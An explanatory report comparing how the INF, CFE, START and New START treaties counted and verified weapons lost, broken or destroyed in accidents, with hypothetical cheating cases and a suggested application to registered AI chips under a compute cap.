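# Arms control accounting rules for weapons lost or destroyed in accidents, and their use for AI chips reported broken

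## How arms treaties count weapons and remove them from the count

An arms control treaty's accounting rules determine which weapons count toward its limits and when they start and stop counting. A weapon usually stops counting when its owner deliberately destroys it by a procedure that the other side can check. But accidents also remove weapons, as when bombers crash, missiles burn or submarines sink. A treaty that limits weapons by number needs a rule for these losses, because otherwise a state could report a weapon lost and hide it. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and many European states wrote such rules into four treaties signed between 1987 and 2010. The rules might also be useful if governments ever limit computing power for artificial intelligence, because governments will then have to count chips, and some owners will report that their chips have broken.

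A treaty-limited item is a weapon, launcher, vehicle or other object whose number a treaty limits. The item is accountable while it counts toward those limits and is subject to the treaty's rules. Removal from accountability is the step by which it stops counting toward the limits.

### The four treaties

| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | In force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
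| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all of them forbidden | 1988–2019 | Ended 2 August 2019 |
| CFE (Conventional Armed Forces in Europe) | States of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact | Tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | From 1992 | Defunct: Russia has left, NATO's members have suspended it |
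| START (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Long-range nuclear missiles, their launchers, heavy bombers, warheads | 1994–2009 | Expired 5 December 2009 |
| New START | United States and Russia | The same classes of weapon, at lower ceilings | 2011–2026 | Expired 5 February 2026, no successor |

START and New START limited three kinds of intercontinental-range weapons: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are fired from underground silos, trucks or trains; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers. START's final limits, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, were 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. New START lowered these limits to 700 and 1,550, and also capped launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. According to the U.S.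 government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators added that cap to prevent "break out", in which a state suddenly deploys launchers it has kept in reserve. A state that falsely reports a missile lost also keeps a reserve, but one that nobody else knows about.

None of the four treaties operates today. The INF Treaty lapsed six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The CFE Treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks and 2,000 attack helicopters each. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed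 Forces in Europe* treats as the treaty's end. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their participation. A replacement looks unlikely. On 5 December 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks called negotiations with the West on conventional weapons unviable until they address the causes of the present security crisis, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

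New START had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once, by the maximum of five years (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023 (NTI, *New START fact sheet*, 2021, later revised). Two days after the treaty expired, the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined Moscow's offer to keep the old limits. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. But China has less reason to accept limits, because it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).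 The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

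### How the parties kept count

A count begins with a declaration. Within 45 days of New START's entry into force, each side gave the other a full set of data on its treaty-limited items. Fresh data followed every six months. The exchange for 1 September 2014, which the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015) made public, put the United States at 794 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia at 528, with 1,642 and 1,643 warheads. (The American figure was lawful, because the ceiling of 700 took effect only in 2018.)

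Owners report totals like these themselves, but the other side could test them because the underlying data covered each missile and its location. Under New START, for example, a solid-fuel ICBM began to count when it first left the factory. Its owner had to announce that exit 48 hours ahead, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite. The owner also had to give the missile a unique identifier, a serial number or mark that no other missile of its type had, and could not change it afterward. When crews later lowered the missile into a silo or lifted it out for maintenance, the owner had five days to send a notification, a formal message with required contents. Notifications normally went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that keep the two governments in continuous contact. Inspectors who visited the base could then read the identifier and compare it with the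 database. If a canister or silo hid the identifier, the owner had to repeat it on the canister or near the launcher.

START had required identifiers only on ICBMs for mobile launchers, which travel on trucks and trains. This makes sense because satellites can count silos, which don't move, while one truck-borne missile looks much like another. For deployed missiles in silos and submarines, START counted each deployed launcher as holding one missile, whether or not it did. New START extended the identifier requirement to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, and the United States planned to use tail numbers for its bombers. The State Department argued in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* that identifiers, together with a notification each time a missile entered or left a launcher, would make the other side's forces much more transparent. Identifiers also make a report of loss easier to disprove.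 If an owner reports losing a particular numbered missile, one later sighting of that number would disprove the report, whereas no single sighting could disprove a report that the owner merely has one missile fewer.

National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites. Both START treaties forbade the parties to interfere with them or hide weapons from them, with exceptions such as normal shelters at missile bases. The first START treaty also let each side ask the other to display weapons in the open, up to seven times a year. If a side named an air base, for example, the owner had 12 hours to move every heavy bomber there into the open. A bomber could stay inside if maintenance had made it hard to move, but the owner had to list it.

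On-site inspections covered what satellite images could not show. START allowed many kinds, including checks of the declared data, counts of the warheads on a missile, and visits to suspect sites to check for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs. Each side could also keep permanent monitors at the factories that made these missiles. New START cut the program to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors could confirm that a base held what its owner had declared and nothing more, but they had no general right to search the rest of the country.

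### The routes out of the count

Under START, a treaty-limited item stayed in the count until it was removed in a way the treaty recognized. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* lists these ways and the items eligible for each. The right-hand column below adds what the other side could still look at afterward.

| Route | Items that could use it | What remained to look at |
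|---|---|---|
| Elimination | ICBMs for mobile launchers, launchers of all kinds, heavy bombers | The remains, or an inspector's record of the destruction |
| Conversion | Heavy bombers | The aircraft, now in a different category |
| Flight test | ICBMs for mobile launchers | No missile, but a launch that the owner had announced |
| Static test (firing or dissection on the ground) | ICBMs for mobile launchers | Remains, which the owner then had to eliminate |
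| Accidental loss | ICBMs for mobile launchers, launchers of all kinds, heavy bombers, display items, ground trainers | Possibly nothing |
| Disablement beyond repair | The same items as for accidental loss | The damaged item, which the owner then had to eliminate |
| Static display | Missiles, launchers, heavy bombers | The whole item, inoperable |
| Use as a ground trainer | Heavy bombers | An aircraft without its tail fin or a third of each wing |

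Elimination means making an item permanently unusable for its original purpose by a procedure the treaty accepts. Accidental loss means losing an item in an accident, such as a crash at sea, which may leave nothing to show. Disablement beyond repair means that an item is damaged but still exists, and its owner judges that it cannot be repaired or is not worth repairing. Converting an item, displaying it or using it as a trainer did not remove it from the count entirely, because it moved into another category with its own limits.

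Most of the table omits silo-based ICBMs and SLBMs because START did not limit the number of these missiles outside their launchers, and let the owner disable them by any method it chose. START counted them by their launchers, so an owner would have gained little by falsely reporting that a missile had burned.

Accidental loss differs from the other routes in the table because it comes without warning and may leave only the owner's account as evidence. Each of the other routes left an object behind or involved an event that the owner had announced and the other side could watch for. Under START, an item lost in an accident came off the count once the owner judged it lost and gave notification.

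### One missile that did not burn

Suppose a treaty allows a state 100 missiles and the state has exactly 100, all registered. It falsely reports that a fire has destroyed one of them and moves that missile to an undeclared warehouse. The other side accepts the report. The register now lists 99 missiles, so the state may lawfully build a replacement, which it declares. The register is back at 100, but the state owns 101 working missiles. After five such reports, it would own 105.

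A write-off is the removal of an item from the count because its owner reported it lost or broken. Diversion is moving a counted item to an undeclared use or place while reporting it lost, broken or still where it should be. A false write-off is an attractive form of diversion because it avoids secret production, the hardest part of cheating. A secret missile factory has to escape detection by satellites and perhaps resident monitors. A missile falsely written off was built openly in a declared factory, and its owner knows that it works.

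The usual counting tools do little to detect a false report of loss. The state submits the false figure in its notification, and the data exchange repeats it. The identifier would expose the fraud only if someone read it again, which is unlikely if the weapon is in a warehouse that inspectors have no right to enter. A satellite might show whether there was a fire, but the state could burn down a shed to fake the accident. Detection therefore depends on the evidence that the treaty requires when the state writes off the weapon.

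Whoever judges that evidence can make two errors. The first is accepting a false loss, which leaves a working weapon outside the count. The harm depends on the treaty's limit. Under START, one hidden missile would have added one to a limit of 1,600 and at most ten warheads to a limit of 6,000. Under the INF Treaty, which permitted no missiles of the kind it covered, one hidden missile would have been an outright violation. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the purpose of verification as providing confidence that the sides are keeping to the limits, and enough time to respond if they are not. By that standard, a single false loss is tolerable when the arsenal is large, but a steady run of them is not, since each one accepted makes the next easier to try.

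Refusing to accept a true report of a loss also harms the honest owner. Under a limit of 100 missiles, it could have only 99 for as long as the treaty lasted, because the destroyed missile would still count. The owner might reasonably see the refusal as an accusation and perhaps keep quiet about its next accident. Requiring stricter proof makes accepting a false report less likely but refusing a true one more likely, especially when a weapon lies at the bottom of the sea and the owner has no proof to give. Each party to an arms treaty can be harmed by both mistakes, since each owns weapons that may crash and has to judge the other's reports.

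A limit on computing power would raise the same problem with a much smaller object. A governed AI chip is a data-center processor for AI that a law or agreement requires its owner to register and account for. Developers train and run AI models on these chips, so a cap on computing power is in effect a cap on chips, weighted by their speed. Suppose an owner with 100,000 registered chips falsely reports that 1,000 have burned out, keeps running them in an undeclared building, and legally buys 1,000 replacements. The register lists 100,000 chips, but the owner has 101,000. The extra chips are harder to trace than a missile because they can be carried by hand and satellites cannot follow them. An owner of 100,000 chips will also have real failures to report alongside any false ones.

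## What an owner had to report and prove when an item was lost or broken

Each of the four treaties had a rule for accidents, usually a few lines long, in the technical texts attached to the main treaty. Washington and Moscow helped write all four, yet the rules differ on almost every point, including whether the other side could inspect in person. START made the sharpest distinction between lost and broken items, with a separate rule for each.

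### START: separate rules for lost and broken items

START's accident rules are in Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, signed on 31 July 1991. An owner that judged an item to be accidentally lost only had to send a notification. The item stopped counting from the date of loss given in the notification, and an owner that did not know the date could assume one. The owner did not have to produce wreckage or wait for the other side to agree, and Section VIII gave the other side no right to visit the site of the loss.

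When an item was disabled beyond repair, the owner again made that judgment and sent a notification, but the item still counted after the notification. The owner also had to eliminate it by the procedure for a working item of the same kind, "including inspection", either where it had broken or at a facility the owner had declared for such work. An owner might well prefer not to move a damaged missile. Soviet negotiators maintained that even sound solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their climate-controlled canisters, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*.

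Because the owner had to eliminate a disabled item, inspectors did not need to establish whether it was really beyond repair, which would have been hard. An owner that falsely called a working missile disabled would have gained nothing, because it would have had to destroy the missile, and its count and its arsenal would both have fallen by one.

Under START, the method of verification depended on the item. Inspectors watched the destruction of mobile ICBMs and their launchers, and they could inspect bombers. For missile silos and submarine launch tubes, the treaty relied on satellites. If a missile had exploded and wrecked its silo, no inspector would have come to see the silo destroyed. The owner would have had to dig out the remains to a depth of eight meters, or blow them up to a depth of six, and then leave the hole open for 90 days. Until the owner finished the digging or blasting,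 the ruined silo would still have counted as one deployed missile. When inspectors did come, they confirmed the item's type and signed a factual report. They left it to their government to decide later whether the owner had met its obligations.

Section VIII did not define loss or disablement, and it left the owner to decide which to report. If a truck-borne missile burned in a forest and left a scorched motor case and some nozzles, the owner could call the missile lost, since no missile remained, and take it off the count with one message. The owner could also call it disabled, but would then have to receive inspectors and crush or cut up the remains, which would clearly be more work. The other side could have complained in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties settled practical questions about the treaty.

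The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* required the owner to send a notification within five days of the event. The owner had to give the number and type of the items, their location, the date and, for a mobile ICBM, the data from the unique identifier. For a loss, it also had to give the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date, and the circumstances "if such circumstances are known". For a disablement, it had to describe the circumstances without that exception, presumably because an owner that still has the wreck can find out what happened.

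According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the parties meant these messages to help each side interpret its satellite images and prepare for inspections. A report of a fire at a known place on a known day was useful because analysts could compare images from before and after, but they had almost nothing to compare when a bomber was reported lost somewhere in the North Atlantic.

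The parties had agreed that one event needed only one notification, however many database entries it changed. For example, if a submarine sank with 16 launch tubes full of missiles that START counted at eight warheads each, one notification would take 16 deployed missiles and 128 warheads off the count. The rule required no more evidence for 16 missiles than for one, though few states would try to fake the loss of a submarine, since it has to return to port sooner or later.

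The five-day deadline ran from the event rather than its discovery, so an owner that found out too late could not report on time. Because a lost item stopped counting from a date that the owner supplied, an owner that had exceeded a limit could in principle date a loss to before the excess. The deadline restrained this, since an owner that dated a loss three weeks back would also be admitting that it had reported late. According to the analysis of the notification rules, a party could also suspend most notifications during an operational dispersal, in which it scatters its forces away from their bases. It still had to report any eliminations it carried out in that time, but notices of accidents came under a different heading. Scattered forces are more likely to have accidents, so accident reports could have stopped when accidents were most likely.

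### New START: one rule for both

New START treated lost and broken items alike. Its protocol required an eliminated weapon to be inoperable, so that nobody could use it as a strategic weapon again. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a weapon lost in an accident or disabled beyond repair already met that requirement, so the owner did not have to destroy it. The rule also covered more weapons than START's, because New START tracked individual missiles of every kind, including those for silos and submarines.

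The analysis reads disablement broadly. It includes "considerable financial costs that make recovery or repair impractical". Under this reading, a weapon could leave the count although a workshop could have mended it, because the owner thought the bill too high. The word "recovery" extends the idea to weapons that may not even be badly damaged. A missile canister that slid off a barge into a deep lake might hold a missile in fair condition, and the owner could still write it off if raising it would cost too much. (The U.S. government wrote the analysis for the Senate. It shows how Washington read the rule and did not bind Moscow.)

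New START kept the five-day deadline. The notification had to give the number and type of the items, the location with its coordinates, the date, and the unique identifier. The form also had a space for remarks, which the owner could fill in if it thought more information was necessary. START had required an account of the circumstances, at least where the owner knew them, but in New START's form the owner could leave that out. The other side could then request clarification, and the parties had agreed forms for the request and the reply, but the owner did not have to clarify anything unless asked.

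The change saved work, because an owner with a wreck had to send only one notification. An owner that deliberately eliminated a weapon under New START had to send three: at least 30 days before starting, within five days of starting, and within five days of finishing. It then usually had to leave the remains where satellites could see them for up to 60 days, and some kinds of weapon were also open to inspection for 30 days. The change fitted Presidents Obama and Medvedev's July 2009 instructions to their negotiators, which called for simpler and cheaper verification than START's.

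New START's test, that the weapon no longer works, also solved a problem in START. START required the owner of a broken item to follow the normal elimination procedure, but some items had none. The procedure for bombers began with cutting off the tail section, which the American B-2 does not have. The parties had agreed that nobody would eliminate such an aircraft until their commission had worked out a procedure, so the owner of a burned-out B-2 would have had to wait for the commission or call the aircraft lost. New START's test works for an aircraft of any shape. It also removed the argument over whether burned wreckage is a lost missile or a disabled one.

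Under START, an owner who falsely claimed that a weapon was disabled lost the weapon, whereas under New START the owner kept it, so there was no longer the evidence that destruction provides. Suppose an air force writes off a damaged bomber because repairing it would cost $200 million. Three years later, relations have worsened, the air force has a larger budget, and it decides the repair is worth the money. An honest owner would repair the bomber and return it to the count, while a dishonest owner would repair it and not report it. In either case, the original write-off may have been honest. This is worse than an ordinary false report because no investigation at the time, however thorough, could have uncovered a plan that did not yet exist.

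A cost test is also hard for outsiders to check. Inspectors can see whether a wing is missing, but whether replacing it costs too much depends on whether the factory still makes wings, whether the owner has a retired aircraft to strip for parts, and how badly the owner wants the bomber back. The owner knows these things much better than the other side.

New START partly made up for this by using unique identifiers more widely. If a bomber had been written off, a later sighting of its number would show that the report was false. The owner could paint another bomber's number on it, but would then have to ensure that no inspector or satellite ever saw both aircraft on the same day.

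### The INF Treaty: a right to visit the spot

The INF Treaty's rule is older and, for losses, stricter. It is in Section V of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. If an item was lost or destroyed in an accident, the owner had 48 hours to notify the other side that the item "has been eliminated". The notice had to give the type of item, its approximate or assumed location and the circumstances. The other side could then inspect "the specific point at which the accident occurred". The rule covered launchers, canisters and transport vehicles as well as missiles.

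The protocol has no rule for disabled items, and probably needed none, because the treaty obliged both sides to eliminate every missile of the banned types, whether or not it worked. A damaged missile went through the ordinary procedure, in which an inspector recorded the item beforehand, watched its destruction, and signed for it together with the owner's representative. Only items destroyed or lost in an accident could bypass that procedure, and the visit replaced it for those.

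The inspection was a weaker substitute because inspectors arrived after the event and had to work out what had happened from the remains. They could probably tell a burned missile from a burned truck, but counting the missiles would have been harder. If the owner reported that three missiles had burned in a shed that held only two, inspectors would have had to sort through the nozzles and motor cases in one heap to find that the third was missing. Section V did not require the owner to leave the debris alone for any set period, and it set no deadline for the visit. By comparison, START made an owner leave the remains of an eliminated bomber in the open for 90 days unless inspectors came sooner.

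The right also covered only the specific point of the accident. Inspectors could not use it to search a nearby depot, where a cheating owner would have kept the missile. When the exact location was unknown, for example because a missile went overboard from a ship, the owner could report an assumed one, which left inspectors with no definite site to visit. The right was most useful for fires and crashes on land, which leave remains in a known place.

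The treaty texts do not explain why the INF rule was stricter than START's, but INF's total ban made each report of loss matter more. The ban also made a false report easier to detect later, because any missile of a forbidden type found after the elimination period was illegal, and nobody had to work out whether it was the one that had supposedly burned. Under START, a missile falsely reported lost could have stood unnoticed among hundreds of legal ones.

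The negotiators set no limit on the number of accidents a side could report. They did limit static display, another route that left items undestroyed, to 15 missiles per side. The difference makes sense if a state chooses how many missiles to display but not how many it loses in accidents. But a state can choose how many accidents to invent, and the CFE Treaty's negotiators took this into account.

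### The CFE Treaty: documents and a cap

The CFE Treaty covered tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft, and most member states had to get rid of some. The number of items a state had to remove to reach its ceiling was its reduction liability. Under Section IX of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, a state could count toward this liability an item destroyed in an accident, such as a tank burned in a depot fire.

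To get this credit, a state had to notify all the other parties within seven days of the accident, giving the type of item, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances. A state that missed this deadline could not claim the credit and had to meet its liability in some other way. Within 90 days of the notification, a state claiming the credit also had to send all the other parties documentary evidence, "such as a report of the investigation". If anything about the accident remained ambiguous, the reduction was not complete "until final resolution of the matter".

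These two deadlines addressed a problem that the other treaties did not. A very early report contains little because the owner is still dealing with the accident, while a late one gives the owner time to arrange the evidence. The CFE rule required a short report early, which fixed the date and place, and a full report three months afterward, which had to agree with the first. The documents still came from the state that wanted the credit, and it could have invented both the accident and the investigation. But a longer report offers more to check, because it is likely to name units, serial numbers and dates that might conflict with satellite images or the state's other declarations.

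The CFE Treaty's provision on ambiguities put the burden on the state claiming the loss. A doubtful loss stayed on that state's list of items to destroy until the parties had resolved the doubt, whereas under START it came off the count even while the other side still had doubts. Section IX did not specify which body would resolve them. The natural choice was the Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties met and which also had to approve any new method of destruction.

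Even when it met these requirements, a state could use accidents to reduce its liability in each category of equipment by no more than 1.5 percent of the maximum level for holdings that it had notified when it signed the treaty. This level was the number it could keep after the reductions, not the number it owned at the time. The cap applied separately to each of the five categories, so a state that had lost few helicopters could not use the spare allowance for tanks. Applied to each alliance's overall limits, the cap came to at most 300 tanks and 30 attack helicopters.

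Suppose a state owns 5,000 tanks and has a ceiling of 4,000. Its reduction liability is 1,000 tanks, and it may claim up to 60 of these as accidental losses. If it falsely reports that 60 tanks were destroyed in accidents and the other parties accept its documents, it can destroy 940 tanks and declare 4,000 while still owning 4,060. The cap limits the gain from this fraud to 60 tanks, or 1.5 percent of the ceiling, however good the forged documents are.

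Now suppose that an honest state loses 80 tanks in a real fire and has 4,920 left. It may credit only 60 of the burned tanks, so it must destroy another 940 and ends up with 3,980. The cap leaves it 20 tanks below its ceiling. This penalty is modest because the state may buy replacements, but it would be more serious for a state that could not afford new tanks or whose factories no longer made them.

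The accident cap was harder on states with small forces. It had no minimum, so a state with a ceiling of 66 or fewer in some category could not credit a single accident there, because 1.5 percent of 66 is less than one. Two of the protocol's other caps did have minimums. A state could put one percent of its ceiling or eight items on static display, whichever was greater, and could convert at least 150 tanks to civilian use.

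The protocol capped every way of claiming a reduction, including accidents, except destruction at a reduction site, where inspectors could be present. A state could use no more than 2.5 percent of its tanks as ground targets, for example, and shoot down no more than 200 aircraft as target drones. If a drone survived the attempt to shoot it down and crashed later, the state could in some circumstances claim it as an accident. The negotiators clearly expected some states to claim reductions they had not made. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, they required a state to present each item for destruction as a single assembly, to stop anyone from collecting parts of derelict vehicles and passing them off as real ones. A state with a large reduction liability had the same temptation to invent an accident, and could do so without collecting any parts.

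Section IX applied only to accidents that a state used to meet its reduction liability. After the 40-month reduction period, a state at its ceiling had no liability left, so it recorded any later losses in its ordinary declarations. The parties exchanged information on their equipment every year, as the UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) describes, so a tank that burned in June would be missing from the next year's figures. Section IX required no investigation report for such a loss and set no limit on the number. A state could therefore have carried out the previous section's missile fraud with a tank, and more easily after the reductions than during them, by declaring one tank fewer, hiding that tank, and buying another.

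### The rules side by side

| | START: lost | START: broken | New START: lost or broken | INF: lost or destroyed | CFE: destroyed during reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Owner | Owner | Owner, in practice | Owner, though inspectors could test the claim | Owner, but doubts held up the credit |
| Deadline for notice | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Contents of the notice | Number, type, location and date (both may be assumed), circumstances if known; identifier for mobile ICBMs | Number, type, location, date, circumstances; identifier for mobile ICBMs | Number, type, location, date, identifier; remarks optional | Type, approximate or assumed location, circumstances | Type, date, approximate location, circumstances; documents within 90 days |
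| Right to look | None at the place of loss | Inspectors or satellites, depending on the item | None tied to the accident | Inspectors, at the exact spot | None in the accident rule |
| Duty to destroy | None | Yes, by the normal procedure | None | None | None |
| Cap | None | None | None | None | 1.5 percent of the ceiling in each category |
| When the count changed | On the date given in the notice | After elimination, or a set step in it | On loss or disablement, with notice | On loss or destruction, with notice | On timely notice, unless doubts remained |

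The checks in the table guard against different false reports. If an owner reports a crash in deep water, the INF Treaty's right to visit is useless and START's duty to destroy does not apply. An identifier helps only if the weapon is seen again. The CFE Treaty's cap limits every false report because it does not depend on evidence, but for the same reason it also limits true ones. The parties never combined all these checks in one treaty. A single rule could have included an identifier, a visit, a duty to destroy whatever remained and a cap on unexplained losses, but it would have been more expensive.

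The table also shows that START's rule for broken items was the strongest of the five, while its rule for lost items was among the weakest. An owner who wanted to cheat would therefore have had reason to report an item lost rather than broken.

### A bomber burns on a runway

This example applies the rules of both START and New START to the same imaginary accident. On 1 March, a heavy bomber catches fire while taxiing at its base. Firefighters save most of the airframe, but the owner decides that the aircraft will not fly again.

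Under START, the owner had until 6 March to notify the other side and describe the fire. The bomber continued to count until workers cut off its tail section at a place that was obviously not a joint. If they did this on 20 March, they had until 19 May to finish cutting up the airframe. The pieces then had to lie in the open for another 90 days, until 17 August, unless inspectors came to confirm the aircraft's type and category and finished sooner. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, the drafters set the 60-day limit on the cutting so that neither side could build up a stock of aircraft that no longer counted but were not yet destroyed.

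Under New START the deadline was again 6 March, and the notification gave the bomber's number. After that the owner had no further duty, so it did not have to cut up the aircraft or leave it in the open.

Under START, an owner that falsely reported a bomber lost in an accident so that it could keep the aircraft would have had difficulty, because it needed a wreck to destroy. It could not easily use another complete aircraft of the same type, because START also tracked former bombers, ground trainers and aircraft on display, and taking one would have left a gap elsewhere in the records. The best source would have been the pieces of a bomber that the owner had eliminated earlier and was free to remove once the display period ended. START gave bombers no unique identifiers, so inspectors could confirm the type of aircraft but not which individual aircraft it was. With a fire to help hide the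 age of the cuts, the deception might have worked once.

But a country that wanted to cheat had no reason to go to such trouble, because it could have reported that the bomber had crashed in the ocean. One notification would have removed the aircraft from the count, without a wreck. The country would still have had to make the crash look real, since air forces search for missing crews and an adversary would be suspicious if a bomber disappeared without a search, radio calls or funerals. But START did not require proof of any of these, and an adversary's suspicion would not have put the bomber back on the count.

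Falsely claiming that a bomber had burned on the runway became much more useful under New START, because the owner could now keep the wreck. The owner could even start with a real fire, exaggerate the cost of repairs, write off the bomber and repair it in secret. New START counted each deployed bomber toward all three of its limits, but a bomber at a declared repair facility was not deployed. An owner who openly sent the damaged bomber there could remove it from the totals for deployed weapons and warheads during the repairs, though it would still count toward the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. During that time, the false write-off would therefore gain the owner only one extra place under the 800 limit compared with telling the truth.

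The cheat would gain more once the bomber was mended, by leaving it out of the three totals to which an honest owner would return it. A bomber can carry many warheads, although the treaty counted a deployed one as a single warhead. The cheat could also use the bomber's vacated places in the totals for a missile, since each side could choose its own mix of weapons within the limits.

A bomber is hard to hide. It needs a very large hangar and a long runway, its crews must practice, and satellites monitor airfields. Inspectors visiting the base could compare the aircraft there with the declared list. A cheater would have had to move the bomber somewhere inspectors could not visit and keep it grounded. These difficulties may explain why the negotiators accepted such a light rule for a broken bomber.

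An owner's report of a loss or breakdown is less convincing for a mobile ICBM, because the missile is stored in a sealed canister, needs no practice flights, and fits into an ordinary-looking shed. Under START, inspectors read the unique identifier of a missile reported disabled before its destruction began and then watched the destruction, so the owner had to give up that specific missile. Under New START, the owner sent the same identifier in a message and kept the missile.

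## How items were destroyed so that the other side could confirm it

The treaties' procedures for deliberate destruction are much longer than their accident rules because the drafters had to specify exactly what to cut, burn or crush. The procedures had to do enough damage that the owner could not put the weapon back together, but an overly thorough procedure could cost so much that owners stalled, as several did under the CFE Treaty.

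### A mobile missile, step by step

START's procedure for eliminating a mobile ICBM was among its strictest. At least 30 days before the work began, the owner notified the other side of the number of missiles and canisters, the date and the place, which had to be an elimination facility the owner had already declared. The notice gave the other side time to prepare an inspection team.

Before the inspectors arrived, the owner had to remove the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads down to their targets. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* also let the owner remove the guidance electronics, decoys and propellant, take the missile out of its canister, and separate its stages. START did not restrict what happened to the reentry vehicles, so eliminating a missile did not destroy any warheads. But the owner could not take the propellant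 out in usable condition. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, both sides bonded the propellant to the motor case rather than using insertable cartridges, which a crew could presumably have removed, stored and put back.

On arrival, the inspectors measured the missile and its canister to confirm the type, and read the unique identifier together with the owner's staff. If they could not tell which type was inside a canister, the owner had to help them, for example by opening a maintenance hatch, cutting a viewing hole or taking the missile out. Soviet negotiators resisted a general duty to take missiles out, for safety reasons, but Soviet practice had earlier been more flexible. Roland Lajoie, the first director of the U.S. On-Site Inspection Agency, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that Soviet officials initially said an SS-20 never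 left its canister because it became too unstable. They later took one out, separated its two stages and let American inspectors weigh and measure them.

The identity check had to come first because a burned motor case may no longer show which missile it came from. The owner could then remove any remaining parts it was allowed to keep before the destruction began. Workers burned or blew up any stages that still held solid fuel. They then crushed, flattened, cut in half or blew up the nozzles, the motor cases, the skirts that join the stages, the front section and the mechanism that releases the reentry vehicles. Inspectors watched the whole process.

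The canister had to be destroyed as well. Workers could crush it, blow it up or cut it. If they cut a single-piece canister, they had to cut it into two roughly equal halves, or into three pieces by taking at least 1.5 meters off each end. Soviet negotiators had insisted, as a matter of principle, that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The rule also had a practical benefit, because an intact empty canister looks much like a full one from the outside.

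At the end, the leader of the inspection team and one of the owner's escorts signed a report of what the inspectors had measured and seen. The missile no longer counted once the procedure was complete, and the owner had five days to report the change.

Governments judged compliance later, in their capitals, and the report did not include a verdict. The INF Treaty divided the work in the same way. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, inspectors who saw a departure from the procedure could remind their escorts of the rules and record an unresolved question in the report with a photograph, but neither they nor the escorts could judge compliance. This division makes sense because inspectors at one site cannot know what satellites have seen at another. It also spared the team leader, usually a lieutenant colonel or navy commander, from having to accuse the other superpower of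 breaking a treaty.

START applied part of this procedure to missiles that the owner used up in static tests. Firing a missile on the ground consumes the fuel but leaves the nozzles and motor cases. The owner had to let inspectors examine these remains and then had to crush or cut them, as in an ordinary elimination. If crews dissected the missile, the owner also had to send a notification each time they removed a propellant segment. A flight test required no such work because the missile destroyed itself. The drafters evidently did not regard a used-up missile as destroyed, which fits START's rule that the owner still had to eliminate a broken item.

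### Where to cut, and what the owner could keep

To eliminate a heavy bomber under START, workers had to sever the tail section, remove the wings, and cut the rest of the fuselage in two where the wings had been attached. If they cut the aircraft at an assembly joint, where the factory had fastened two sections together, the sections could be rejoined much as the factory had done it. The tail and fuselage cuts therefore had to be at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that an inspector or a satellite analyst could see that the sections had not merely been unbolted. Workers could detach the wings at any point and by any method. This exception mattered little, because the fuselage cut ruined the part that would have to hold the wings.

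The owner could keep the bomber's engines and any equipment that was not part of the airframe, except what inspectors needed to identify the aircraft. All the procedures required the owner to destroy the parts that made an item a weapon, or that would be hardest to replace, and let the owner salvage the rest. This reduced the cost of disarming, but it also let the owner accumulate spare parts that might have gone into a secret weapon.

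Much of a road-mobile launcher could be salvaged. The launcher is a heavy truck with a frame that raises the missile upright. Workers had to remove this frame and cut it in half, remove the supports that level the truck for firing, and cut off the mountings for both. They also had to cut at least 0.78 meters off the chassis behind the rear axle and cut that piece in two. The owner could then use the truck for any purpose consistent with the treaty. Soviet negotiators had wanted this because they hoped to put military vehicles to productive use in the economy. Rail-mobile launchers could not be reused this way, because workers had to cut the railcar in half.

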